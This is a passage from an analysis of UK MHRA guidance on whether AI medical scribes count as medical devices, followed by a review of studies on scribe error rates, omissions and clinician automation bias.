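### Saving a note that nobody has checked

The MHRA has not said how it would treat that product or the four others discussed below. Each answer is therefore an interpretation of the guidance and the UK MDR 2002, and the agency or a court could reject it.

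Suppose a scribe writes up Cole's appointment and saves the note straight to his record, but orders nothing. Bristows thinks Example 8 implies, but does not confirm, that this scribe is a medical device. The firm thinks this is probably right, because it is hard to describe software as merely assisting with an administrative task if no human is involved.

This is a good prediction of how the MHRA would react, but the statute gives it less support. Under the regulations, a product's status depends on its purpose, and a lack of supervision doesn't change that purpose. The CJEU's exclusion in *Snitem* for software that only archives, collects or transmits data does not depend on anyone checking the data first. A scribe that only records and files a word-for-word transcript is therefore probably not a device, even if nobody reviews the transcript.

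The case for treating an unreviewed summary as a device is stronger. The next doctor will read it as a reliable account of the appointment, although nobody who was there has confirmed it. This fits the sentence that the MHRA left out of its July guidance, about software that interprets data when the clinician does not review the raw data. It also fits European Commission guidelines that the CJEU cited in *Snitem*. Under those guidelines, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose and it creates or modifies medical information to inform the user about a particular patient.

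The MHRA would therefore probably treat the summariser as a medical device if nobody reviews its summaries. It would still have to explain why a summary that counts as record-keeping when Dr Anand approves it becomes clinical advice without her approval. The maker's best argument would be that a missing safety check makes a product riskier without changing its purpose.

Saving a note can also set off other processes. If the scribe files a code for high blood pressure, the practice's system might automatically invite Cole for a yearly check. Jury includes "triggering clinical workflows without clinician review" among the automated actions likely to make a scribe a device. Inviting every patient with that code is closer to administration than to treatment, but a maker that advertised the trigger as a way to manage patients' blood pressure would give its product a medical purpose.

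Few suppliers to the NHS in England should need to argue about this. NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve outputs before any further action, whether or not the product is a device. A supplier can follow that instruction, and avoid the legal question, by requiring the doctor to approve each note before the software saves it.

### A code for a condition that nobody named

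Suppose the scribe suggests the code for type 2 diabetes based on Cole's thirst, tiredness and disturbed nights, and Dr Anand can accept or reject it. The product in Example 4 "does not deduce diagnoses or codes from any implicit information", so that example does not cover this scribe. Falling outside Example 4 does not by itself make the scribe a medical device, because the MHRA does not say that every product outside Examples 1 to 5 is one.

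Software that works out a diabetes code from symptoms is very probably a medical device. The code is a suggested diagnosis in a different format, and in Example 9 the MHRA treats suggested diagnoses as medical even when a clinician reviews them. In its 2022 guidance, the MHRA counted software as diagnostic if it either made a diagnosis alone or supplied information for making one. The maker could call the feature "coding support", but the doctor would still learn from it that her patient may have diabetes. The RCP has argued that scribes effectively provide decision support when their summaries inform diagnosis, treatment or coding, and that is true of this feature.

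A scribe that infers a condition the doctor clearly has in mind is harder to classify. Suppose Cole comes back a month later and Dr Anand tells him, "Your sugar is still too high, so I'm starting you on metformin." She has not said "diabetes", but most people who take metformin have it, and she would learn nothing new from a suggested diabetes code.

This scribe also goes beyond record-keeping under the wording of Example 4, because it relies on an implicit diagnosis. Its maker could reasonably argue that, under the statutory test, it only records a decision the doctor has made. That argument should succeed if the software is limited to diagnoses the clinician has already reached. But that limit is difficult to build, because doctors also prescribe metformin to some people who are at high risk of diabetes but do not have it. A scribe that added the code for diabetes to such a patient's record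 would be supplying a diagnosis the doctor had not made. The MHRA's requirement that terms be explicitly mentioned is strict, but it gives makers a rule they can test.

### A prompt about "missing" data

Example 3 allows a scribe to present its output as "reminders or checks for potentially missing data", which the clinician can accept or reject. The MHRA does not say what the data would be missing from.

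After Cole's appointment, one scribe might display "Amlodipine: time of day not recorded" because a field in the medication list is empty. Another might display "Weight loss: not recorded". Unexplained weight loss, like thirst, is a common sign of diabetes, so a doctor who sees this prompt just after hearing about thirst is likely to think of diabetes. Both prompts look like reminders to complete the record, but the second amounts to advice to ask about weight loss.

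NHS England is more cautious about such prompts. It wants suppliers to explain what safeguards make it unlikely that a user will get a scribe to propose diagnoses or "identify missing consultation components", especially for scribes not registered as medical devices. NHS England therefore groups missing components with diagnoses, while the MHRA lists missing data under administrative work. The two positions are consistent only if the MHRA means gaps in a form and NHS England means gaps in the doctor's questioning.

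That is probably the right place to draw the line, and a maker can apply it by asking whether the prompt depends on the patient's symptoms. Software that checks for a recorded weight at every blood pressure appointment is working through a form. The MHRA said in 2022 that software is unlikely to be a device if it just follows the path of a procedure and makes no decisions. That check would still be administrative even if it led Dr Anand to Cole's diabetes. If the software instead prompts Dr Anand to ask about weight loss because Cole mentioned thirst, it is suggesting a line of enquiry, and a product designed to do this is probably a device.

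The distinction is harder to maintain with a language model. If a maker tells the model to point out anything missing from the note, without giving it a fixed list, some of the model's prompts will probably depend on the patient's symptoms. A maker that wants to stay outside device law would do better to specify the fields its software checks.

### An order the doctor never gave

Dr Anand asked only for a kidney function test. Suppose the scribe also drafts an order for an HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over the previous two to three months, and leaves it on her screen for her to approve.

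A scribe that drafts an order the doctor didn't say aloud is probably a device, even if she must approve the order before it is placed. The MHRA's announcement gave "placing orders without clinician review" as its example of automated action, which this scribe doesn't do, but the same sentence separately covers products intended to support diagnosis or treatment. A draft order for a diabetes test prompts the doctor to consider diabetes as clearly as a written suggestion would. In Example 6, options for follow-up are among the "insights" that make the scribe a device, even though the clinician decides what to do with them.

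The answer changes if the doctor asked for the test in shorthand, as many would, with something like "let's do the usual bloods". If the practice keeps a fixed list of tests for patients with high blood pressure, including HbA1c, a scribe that drafts every test on the list has looked up what Dr Anand meant. That should count as the kind of structured data that Example 3 allows. If there is no such list and the model chooses tests to suit Cole's symptoms, it is making a recommendation. The order on the screen would look the same in both cases, so a hospital or the MHRA would have to find out how the software produced it.

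Doses raise the same problem. Dr Anand might say "let's put your amlodipine up" without giving a number, and the scribe might enter 10 mg, the usual next step from 5 mg. The MHRA has long regarded software as most likely to be a device if its maker intends it to influence the actual treatment, and gives dose as its first example. A product built to fill in missing doses therefore probably has a medical purpose, and the safer design leaves the field empty for the doctor.

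### A letter that selects from years of records

Dr Anand's letter to the surgical team could draw on anything in Cole's thirty-year record. Suppose the scribe includes a slightly raised blood sugar result from 2019 that she had forgotten. The result was already in the record, but the software picked it out from thousands of entries, and a surgeon who reads it beside the remark about thirst may well suspect diabetes.

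Example 5 appears to cover this letter. The MHRA allows the draft to include information from the patient's record and sets no limit on how far back the software may search or how it selects what to include. The agency was more hesitant in a guide to clinical investigations of devices (MHRA, 2025). There it said that software that only reproduces a paper document is unlikely to be a device, but software that provides "some form of summarisation" may be one.

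The MHRA's guide to mental health software offers a closer comparison. It gives a low functionality rating to a record system that staff can search by NHS number or appointment date. It gives a high rating to a dashboard that shows each patient's current medication and last review and also ranks patients by clinical risk. The guide attributes the high rating to a calculation that users cannot easily verify, which must mean the ranking. It therefore seems acceptable for software to pull selected facts out of a record, but not to use them to assess the patient.

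On that basis, a letter-writing scribe is probably not a device if it selects information from the record by fixed categories, such as current medicines, allergies and the latest test results. It probably is one if its maker designs it to find entries that could explain the patient's symptoms, because choosing evidence for a possible diagnosis is part of diagnosing. Many scribes will fall in between, using a model instructed to include "relevant history". Their makers can reasonably rely on Example 5 as it stands, provided "relevant" means what the recipient of a routine letter would expect to see.

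The clinician's review offers less protection here than it does for a summary. Dr Anand took part in the conversation, so she can compare a summary with what she remembers, but she has not reread thirty years of records. She can confirm that the 2019 result is correct by looking it up, but if the scribe has left out a bad reaction to an anaesthetic in 1998, nothing in the draft will alert her. She would have to go through the record herself to find the omission, which is the work the scribe was supposed to save her. The MHRA warned about a similar situation in 2022, in which clinicians may rely on software's output without looking at the source.

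## Whether summarising a consultation is a medical function

A scribe that infers a code or drafts an order nobody gave does more than summarise. But critics of the MHRA's guidance also object to its treatment of ordinary summaries. They argue that software that selects what goes into a patient's notes already takes part in medical decisions, even if it suggests nothing and a clinician checks its work. This mostly describes the software correctly, but it is a weaker reading of the UK MDR 2002, under which a product's status as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. The critics therefore have a better case for changing the law than for claiming the MHRA misapplied it.

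### From selecting facts to supporting decisions

The argument for treating summarising as a medical function is that choosing what to include from a conversation requires judging what is clinically relevant, and that the software supports later clinicians' decisions because they act on the summary.

In its response to the guidance, the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) calls scribes "inference machines" because choosing what to include in a summary involves automated judgements about relevance, significance and meaning. The RCP finds it hard to deny that the software is providing decision support "in all but name" when doctors use the summaries for diagnosis, treatment or coding.

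The MHRA has no reason to dispute that a summariser chooses what to include, since a summary that left nothing out would be a transcript. A summariser also has to interpret what was said. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation, taken from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, in which a clinician suggested a thumb spica (a rigid splint) and then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the spica as applied. A transcript would have kept both remarks and let the reader see which treatment the clinician chose. This was one error by one product, but every summariser has to make such choices.

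Whether such a choice is a clinical judgement depends on what the scribe leaves out. Dropping a chat about parking takes no medical knowledge, but judging whether to drop Martin Cole's remark that he is tired, always thirsty and up twice a night does. A scribe might leave the remark out because it has little to do with blood pressure. Dr Anand missed its significance when she heard it, so she might well not notice that it was missing from the note, and the next doctor would have no record of it.

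The MHRA's conditions do little to prevent omissions, because they only limit what a summariser may add. Leaving out a patient's thirst could delay a diagnosis of diabetes, just as a misleading suggestion could. The only protection in the MHRA's example is the clinician's review.

Other critics are concerned about more than individual facts. Lucas Seuren, a co-author of a research review described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* (2026), warns that patients' stories may be lost, further disadvantaging people whom health services already marginalise. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, worry that scribes remove moments when clinical thinking happens. If doctors do part of their thinking while writing the note, a scribe replaces some of that thinking as well as the typing.

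Some experts see selection at an even earlier stage. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports their concern about "lossy compression", in which the software discards sound it treats as inessential before it transcribes the rest. Lost sound may well cause errors, but this is a poor argument for device status, because phone calls and ordinary digital recordings also discard sound without anyone judging what is clinically relevant. The argument from selection therefore does not apply to a scribe that only transcribes, although the RCP is concerned that the MHRA has not included all scribes used in healthcare.

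Nobody seriously disputes that later clinicians act on the notes. But that doesn't settle whether summarising is a medical function, because "supporting a decision" can mean either informing the doctor of what happened or proposing what to do. If informing were enough, a dictation program would be a medical device whenever a doctor later read the dictated note. The critics can reply that a summariser chooses what goes into the note and a dictation program does not. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a summariser gives advice.

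### The MHRA's two analogies

The MHRA regards documenting a consultation as administrative work, however useful the document turns out to be, so it does not consider a scribe whose maker intends it only to document to be a medical device. The MHRA compares such a scribe to software that reproduces a medical text on a screen and software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts.

The digitised text illustrates the general principle well. It is a fair comparison for a transcript but a poor one for a summary, because the software selects nothing and the text is not about the patient in the room. A program that picked out the three textbook paragraphs most relevant to Cole would be closer to a summary, but the MHRA's example does not cover that program.

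The MHRA says that doctors who consult reference information rely on their own knowledge, but this point applies less well to a patient's notes. Medical training may help a doctor spot a mistake in a textbook, but a doctor who was not at the appointment cannot use that training to work out what Cole said.

A summary of a meeting is the better analogy because it involves selecting what to include, but it assumes the point in dispute. Suppose cancer specialists meet to agree one patient's treatment, and the software's summary omits their request for another scan first. Anyone who thinks summarising a consultation is a medical function will think the same of summarising this meeting. If the experts were discussing research in general, the MHRA's answer would be easy to accept, but no patient's care would depend directly on the summary. The MHRA does not say which kind of meeting it means. In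 either kind, the experts are also likely to state their conclusions in professional terms, whereas a patient may mention the most important symptom in passing.

A medical secretary would have been a more useful comparison. A secretary who turns a doctor's rough notes into a letter has to decide what to include and needs some medical knowledge to do it well, but nobody would say the secretary is diagnosing the patient. This supports the MHRA's central claim that choosing what to write down can take clinical knowledge without being a clinical act, though it does not show that software does the job safely.

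### What the present law says

The legal question is narrower than the public argument and depends on the definition in the UK MDR 2002, the maker's stated purpose and the case law, above all the CJEU's ruling in *Snitem*. The analogies help explain the MHRA's reading but have no legal force.

The critics' best legal argument is that medical notes exist largely to guide a patient's later care. A company that builds software to write them knows this, so it arguably intends its product to contribute to treatment. In 2025 Burges Salmon took a similar view of the rules then in place, and applied it to any output that became part of a patient's record, except a verbatim transcript. The European Commission guidelines cited in *Snitem* also offer some support, because they cover software that creates medical information about a particular patient.

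But those guidelines also require a medical purpose, which is the point in dispute. If contributing to the record were enough, the same reasoning would cover routine letters, medication lists and perhaps much of the record system. The MHRA's reading avoids that result and fits *Snitem* better. It is probably correct, though a court could disagree. European regulators may be moving the other way under their newer law, since The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes an apparent push towards treating scribes as devices.

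The RCP does not say that the MHRA has misread the regulations. Much of its statement concerns gaps in oversight, harm to patients and loss of confidence, while the other side raises arguments about cost and speed. None of these determines a maker's purpose, so they do not settle whether a summariser is a device.

### What the law ought to say

Those considerations do matter when deciding what the law should be. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, welcomes the guidance in its position statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), arguing that regulation should be proportionate to risk. It describes device status for administrative scribes as "always a cautionary, interim position" and praises the MHRA for reviewing its approach as the evidence and the market matured.

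"Interim" reasonably describes NHS England's former buying rule, but not a product's legal status. The definition of a device did not change in July 2026, so a plain summariser either had a medical purpose all along or never had one. "Cautionary" is more accurate. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, had earlier reported that the MHRA advised using only scribes registered as medical devices. One reason the agency gave was the risk of hallucination, in which the software writes something that nobody said. That risk remains, and techUK cites no study showing that the evidence has matured enough to drop the precaution.

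techUK also objects to a framework that "imposes identical requirements on an AI scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm". The former rule did not do this. NHS England asked only for self-declared Class I status for a summarising scribe, while software that provides a diagnosis needs outside certification. Nor does the new guidance follow risk, since two identical summarisers can fall on opposite sides of the line because of their advertising. techUK's principle may be a sensible basis for a new law, but the MHRA applied a test of purpose.

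techUK made a stronger argument in its response to an MHRA consultation, published in February 2026. Its members warned that classing too much AI as a medical device, and taking too long over compliance, pushes clinicians towards unregulated "shadow" tools. If so, a stricter rule could leave patients less protected. There is some sign of this in the NHS, where officials complained in June 2025 that clinicians were widely using non-compliant scribes. But those clinicians may not have known the rules, so the complaint does not show that device status drove them to these products.

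The Royal College of General Practitioners also wants regulation to be proportionate to risk, but reaches the opposite conclusion. In its response to the same consultation, RCGP (2026) said that AI tools in general practice should by default be at least Class II devices. It rated the existing framework as too loose and asked for a complete overhaul. Six months later, the MHRA placed ordinary summarisers outside the framework. The two organisations agree on the principle but disagree about how dangerous the tools are, which only evidence about errors and their consequences can settle.

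Doctors' representatives had doubts about scribes even when the NHS required them to have medical device status. In June 2025 the British Medical Association (BMA) told GPs to check that a product had Class I registration, according to Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025). The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes* reports that when NHS England opened its supplier registry in January 2026, two senior BMA figures, David Strain and Mark Coley, criticised the "impulsive rollout" of 19 devices that had not been evaluated or shown to be accurate. Registration had not satisfied them, so restoring the Class I rule would not meet their objection.

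The BMJ reported that the guidance had dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is teaching clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Heidi has a commercial interest in that answer, although better training would help whether or not scribes are regulated as medical devices.

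Supporters of the guidance have mainly praised its clarity. In the MHRA's announcement, Mary Dixon-Woods, a Cambridge professor who directs a health research institute, calls it timely and very helpful in distinguishing devices from other scribes. Haris Shuaib, an NHS scientist who also runs the company Newton's Tree, says it will help the NHS adopt scribes more consistently. A clear rule is useful to hospitals and suppliers whichever scribes it classes as devices, so neither comment does much to show whether summaries belong outside device law.

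Polling offers some support to each side. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published two weeks before the guidance, reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in which 45% were comfortable with scribes recording, transcribing and summarising, compared with 37% for creating letters. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, concludes that people prefer administrative uses to those involving clinical judgement. But the 45% figure combines summarising with recording and transcribing, so it cannot show whether the public sees summarising as a clinical task. In the same poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch wants regulators to set consistent national standards for such checks, which they could do without making every scribe a medical device.

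Anne Kinderlerer, the RCP's clinical digital health lead, warns that under-regulating scribes now risks "a much larger correction further down the line". Failures could make staff and the public lose confidence in scribes, and regulators might then impose tighter restrictions than they would have needed at the start.

This is plausible, but it assumes that device status would prevent or expose failures that other checks miss, and past safety reporting gives limited support for that. Before the guidance, the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme for safety problems received only five reports about scribes in twelve months, according to an HSJ story reproduced by Patient Safety Learning. Experts told HSJ that many providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it, so the low number is no evidence that scribes are safe. It does suggest that device status alone did not bring problems to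 light.

Kinderlerer also fears that the decision will leave the NHS with fragmented tools that cannot integrate effectively. This concern is less convincing, because a scribe can be a medical device and still not connect to the patient record.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, may provide a better test of the warning. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports that HSSIB is investigating scribes in hospitals because adoption is accelerating "while the safety implications are not fully understood". According to HSSIB's *The use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*, investigators will examine how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm, and expect to report in summer 2027. Evidence of serious harm could still influence the law on AI devices, which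 the government has committed to reforming (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026).

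## Errors in AI notes and whether clinicians catch them

The MHRA leaves an ordinary scribe outside device law partly because a clinician reviews its draft. In studies published in 2025 and 2026, many drafts contained a mistake, and a small percentage contained one that could seriously harm the patient. Omissions were the most common mistake in most of these studies. Hardly anyone has measured how many of these mistakes clinicians catch.

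### How often drafts are wrong

The most relevant error rates come from doctors who used a scribe with real patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who drafted 7,545 notes with a scribe in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the appointment. They found that 18% omitted something they would have written down themselves, 11.5% contained a hallucination, and 9.3% misused something that people really said, for example by attributing it to the wrong person.

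The doctors also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts, but they had volunteered for the pilot and worked from memory, so they probably missed some errors.

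Error rates per sentence look much lower. Elham Asgari and colleagues, a team linked to the scribe maker TORTUS, had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. The notes came from 450 simulated NHS consultations, according to TORTUS's leaflet on the study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. On average, the software invented 1.5% of the notes' content and omitted 3.5% of the transcripts' content. The reviewers rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as clinically significant.

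These figures are consistent with the Californian ones. If 1.5% of sentences are invented and the errors fall at random, a note of 20 sentences has about a one in four chance of containing at least one. A hospital therefore can't directly compare one supplier's rate per sentence with another's rate per note.

The largest recent audit of products on sale shows how much the result also depends on who counts the errors. For *One note in three*, the preprint that includes the thumb spica error, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Some of the consultations were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, some were simulated American appointments, and the team wrote the rest. AI models searched the notes for errors, and different AI models tried to refute each one in two further reviews. At least one error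 survived in 31.3% of the notes. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system would have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. The reviewers' instructions affected the results much more. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%. When the team told one of the models to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, the share rose to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues conclude that neither figure is the true rate. Their company sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in the subject, but they have published their instructions and the errors they found for others to check.

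An error rate for scribes also means little without one for the notes that clinicians write themselves. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave five standard cases to 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers and asked 30 people to rate the notes, and the human notes scored higher (HealthDay, *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*, 2026). The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). The result is weaker than it looks because the raters used a modified version of a standard scale, and an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes had found almost no agreement between two people using the original scale on the same note.

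Doctors' notes also contain invented details. In a supplier's own comparison, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same appointments. The rate for doctors' notes is high enough that the reviewers may have been applying a very strict standard. What matters for patients is how many errors a scribe adds or removes overall, and these two comparisons are too different to give a number.

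### Why omissions are harder to find

Most audits find that scribes leave things out more often than they make things up. Fox and colleagues collect the earlier results. Joshua Biro and colleagues tested two products and found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Taylor Anderson and colleagues tested five products on 14 acted appointments and found that 76% of errors were omissions. Their study also found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to The Hospitalist. In the audit of three scribes, omissions made up only 23% of errors, but its strict reviewers tended to reject reported omissions because whether a fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement.

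A clinician can notice a false statement on the page and delete it, but to correct an omission she has to realise that something is missing and then reconstruct it from memory. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this brings back part of the work the scribe was meant to remove. Omissions are hardest to catch when the clinician missed the significance of the fact at the time, as Dr Anand did with Cole's thirst.

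Another program could check the draft, but current ones are poor at detecting omissions. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a known fact from each of 298 notes and asked AI checkers to find the faulty ones. Ordinary checkers were good at detecting added or altered content but did little better than chance on missing content. The team's best method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact notes. A more cautious method caught 24.6%, with fewer false alarms.

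Some false statements are easy to miss because they look like good record-keeping. Two of the three scribes in the audit recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls the clinician had said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash as an examination finding. Another scribe halved a dose of paracetamol in its note. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a hospital to withhold an important drug during a heart attack.

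Errors become more likely when several people are in the room. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors described one draft that attributed the spouse's transplant history to the patient and another that included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to ask about it.

### Accents and speech impairments

A controlled test in Bristol supports NHS England's warning about speech disorders, at least for some disorders, but found no clear effect of accent. Thomas Draper and colleagues tested one scribe in simulated GP consultations between January and September 2025 and reported the results in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*.

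To test accents, the researchers kept the words of each consultation the same and changed the voice. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a summary of the published study, lists American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish synthetic voices, along with some human speakers, across 70 consultations. The number of errors did not differ significantly with the patient's or the doctor's accent. Omissions were slightly more common for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers also had actors play patients with five personalities in 20 consultations, and again found no significant difference.

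This is only partly reassuring, because 70 consultations spread over so many voices could easily miss a modest effect, and synthetic speech in a quiet laboratory is easier to transcribe than a worried patient in a busy clinic. Doctors who use scribes in practice blame accents and unclear sound for some of the mistakes they correct.

The scribe transcribed speakers with a cleft palate almost perfectly, but it was far less accurate for people with a phonological impairment, who replace or drop sounds in regular patterns. It also made substantial errors with speakers who had articulation problems. The recordings were not medical conversations, so the researchers checked only the transcripts. However, a scribe working from a bad transcript is unlikely to write a good note, so a clinician treating a patient with a phonological or articulation problem would have to check the draft more closely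 or switch the scribe off.

### The NHS pilots and the time saved

In one of the fullest NHS evaluations, Oxford University Hospitals staff tried four scribes (Accurx Scribe, Tortus, Heidi and Lyrebird) on wards and in outpatient clinics from July to November 2025. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026) gives these dates. The trust's announcement, *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026), describes the records as consistently accurate, "with only minor edits needed".

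Across 398 uses of the scribes, clinicians made 126 edits to correct clinical information and 24 to remove hallucinations, according to the evaluation report quoted in HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026). In the survey after the pilot, 44.4% of users said they had encountered at least one hallucination. The scribes had recorded advice that nobody gave, added a person who was not in the room, and invented a child's growth measurements. The worst errors tended to occur in complex or unstructured appointments with several speakers.

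These corrections show that many clinicians were checking the notes, which supports the MHRA's position, but the edit log doesn't include errors that nobody corrected.

Oxford found little difference between the four products. A study of scribes in primary care found the opposite, and BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) warns buyers that performance varies significantly. The type of appointment may matter more than the brand in a busy hospital, whereas testing every product on the same recordings will show differences between them. A hospital would be unwise to rely on either result without testing a product in its own clinics.

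In the Oxford results, about 88% of clinicians reported measurable time savings, and 22.2% said they saved an hour or more a day. The share who spent five to ten hours of their own time on paperwork fell from 24.2% to 2.2%. These figures are all the clinicians' own estimates.

Great Ormond Street Hospital's evaluation is the main evidence behind NHS England's supplier registry. At five of the nine sites, observers timed clinicians' activities first without the scribe and then with it, according to the hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other four sites supplied only surveys and interviews. TORTUS provided the software and kept it unchanged throughout. Observed timings are better evidence than recollection, but anything else that changed between the two phases could have affected them.

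In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 American outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to work as usual. Doctors with a scribe reported a significantly lower workload, by 39.9 points on a standard scale for DAX and 31.7 for Nabla, according to the systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. The trial covered 48,349 appointments with a scribe, but the researchers surveyed doctors about errors and did not audit the notes.

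The review found only two randomised trials. Its pooled estimate of time saved favoured scribes, but the margin of error included no saving at all. *Beyond Time Saved* cites another review, which pooled 14 studies, mostly of low quality, and found a moderate reduction in documentation work. Doctors may benefit even if scribes save little time. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 American clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though the study had no randomised comparison group.

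Careful checking uses up some of the time that a scribe saves. *For the record*, a review published in September 2026, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. NHS England expects scribes to save two or three minutes per consultation. Both figures can be right if writing the note by hand would have taken about seven minutes, but they leave little time for a thorough review. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports another simulation, in which paperwork fell from 36.3% of the appointment to 11.2%, but appointments were not significantly shorter once clinicians had reviewed and edited the notes.

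Few studies of AI scribes have measured safety, and those that did seldom used standard measures, according to the first phase of a national evaluation of scribes in the NHS, summarised in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026). That phase did find consistent evidence that scribes reduce documentation time. The next phase will study scribes at several NHS sites. A separate pilot in the Royal Devon's emergency departments aims, among other things, to maintain the safety and quality of records, according to NIHR's *AI voice technology pilot in emergency departments*.

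### Whether clinicians catch the errors

The main danger in relying on clinicians to review AI notes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, says this bias is worse under time pressure or a heavy workload, the conditions that lead hospitals to buy scribes. The agency adds that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the time savings they were promised. Delegates at the MHRA's February workshop expected clinicians to check less as a scribe proved reliable, so a good product can make the problem worse.

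Wrong AI suggestions can sharply reduce clinicians' accuracy in other parts of medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested rating. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

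A doctor checking a scribe's note is better placed than those radiologists, because she took part in the conversation and is not asking the software for an opinion. The effect may also have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In a related experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. Still, both experiments show that medical expertise only partly protects against plausible mistakes, which are the kind scribes usually make.

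The closest experiment on AI-written notes comes from NYU Langone Health in New York, which tested summaries of hospital stays rather than notes of consultations. The hospital used an AI tool for 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by doctors, and that senior doctors who then reviewed the results found more inaccuracies in the ones that had started with AI. Automation bias is a natural explanation for the missed errors, though the AI's errors may simply have been harder to spot. The second review caught errors that the first had missed, but a scribe's note normally gets only one review.

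A supplier's preprint, which Fox and colleagues cite, compared two ways of checking AI notes from 385 consultations. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The researchers had deliberately made one method more sensitive than the other, so the difference doesn't show how many errors the clinicians missed. In related work, ten clinicians who judged whether flagged errors were genuine agreed with each other only moderately better than chance. Without agreement on what counts as an error, a hospital cannot measure how many its doctors miss.

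Editing records are an imperfect measure of how carefully doctors check AI notes. At UC Davis, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, which Bala (2026) presents as a sign of the temptation to stop checking. But doctors in the same pilot found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so an unedited note may not have needed any changes. The variation between doctors is more worrying. On average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the words in a draft and another changed 69.3%. Some of this must reflect personal style, but it is hard to believe that they all checked equally carefully.

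There is also evidence that review works. *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This supports the MHRA's view that a checked draft is much safer than an unchecked one. However, 7.8% is still a significant error rate, and misheard words are easier to spot than a language model's fluent errors.

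*From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 paper on training junior doctors, points out that review protects patients only if clinicians can find the errors and actually carry out the check, and that published studies of scribes have tested neither condition. Fox and colleagues say their own audit didn't test them either, and propose giving clinicians notes with known errors and counting how many they find at a realistic speed. Until someone does this, the MHRA's reliance on review is a reasonable assumption with little direct evidence behind it.

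### When an error reaches the record

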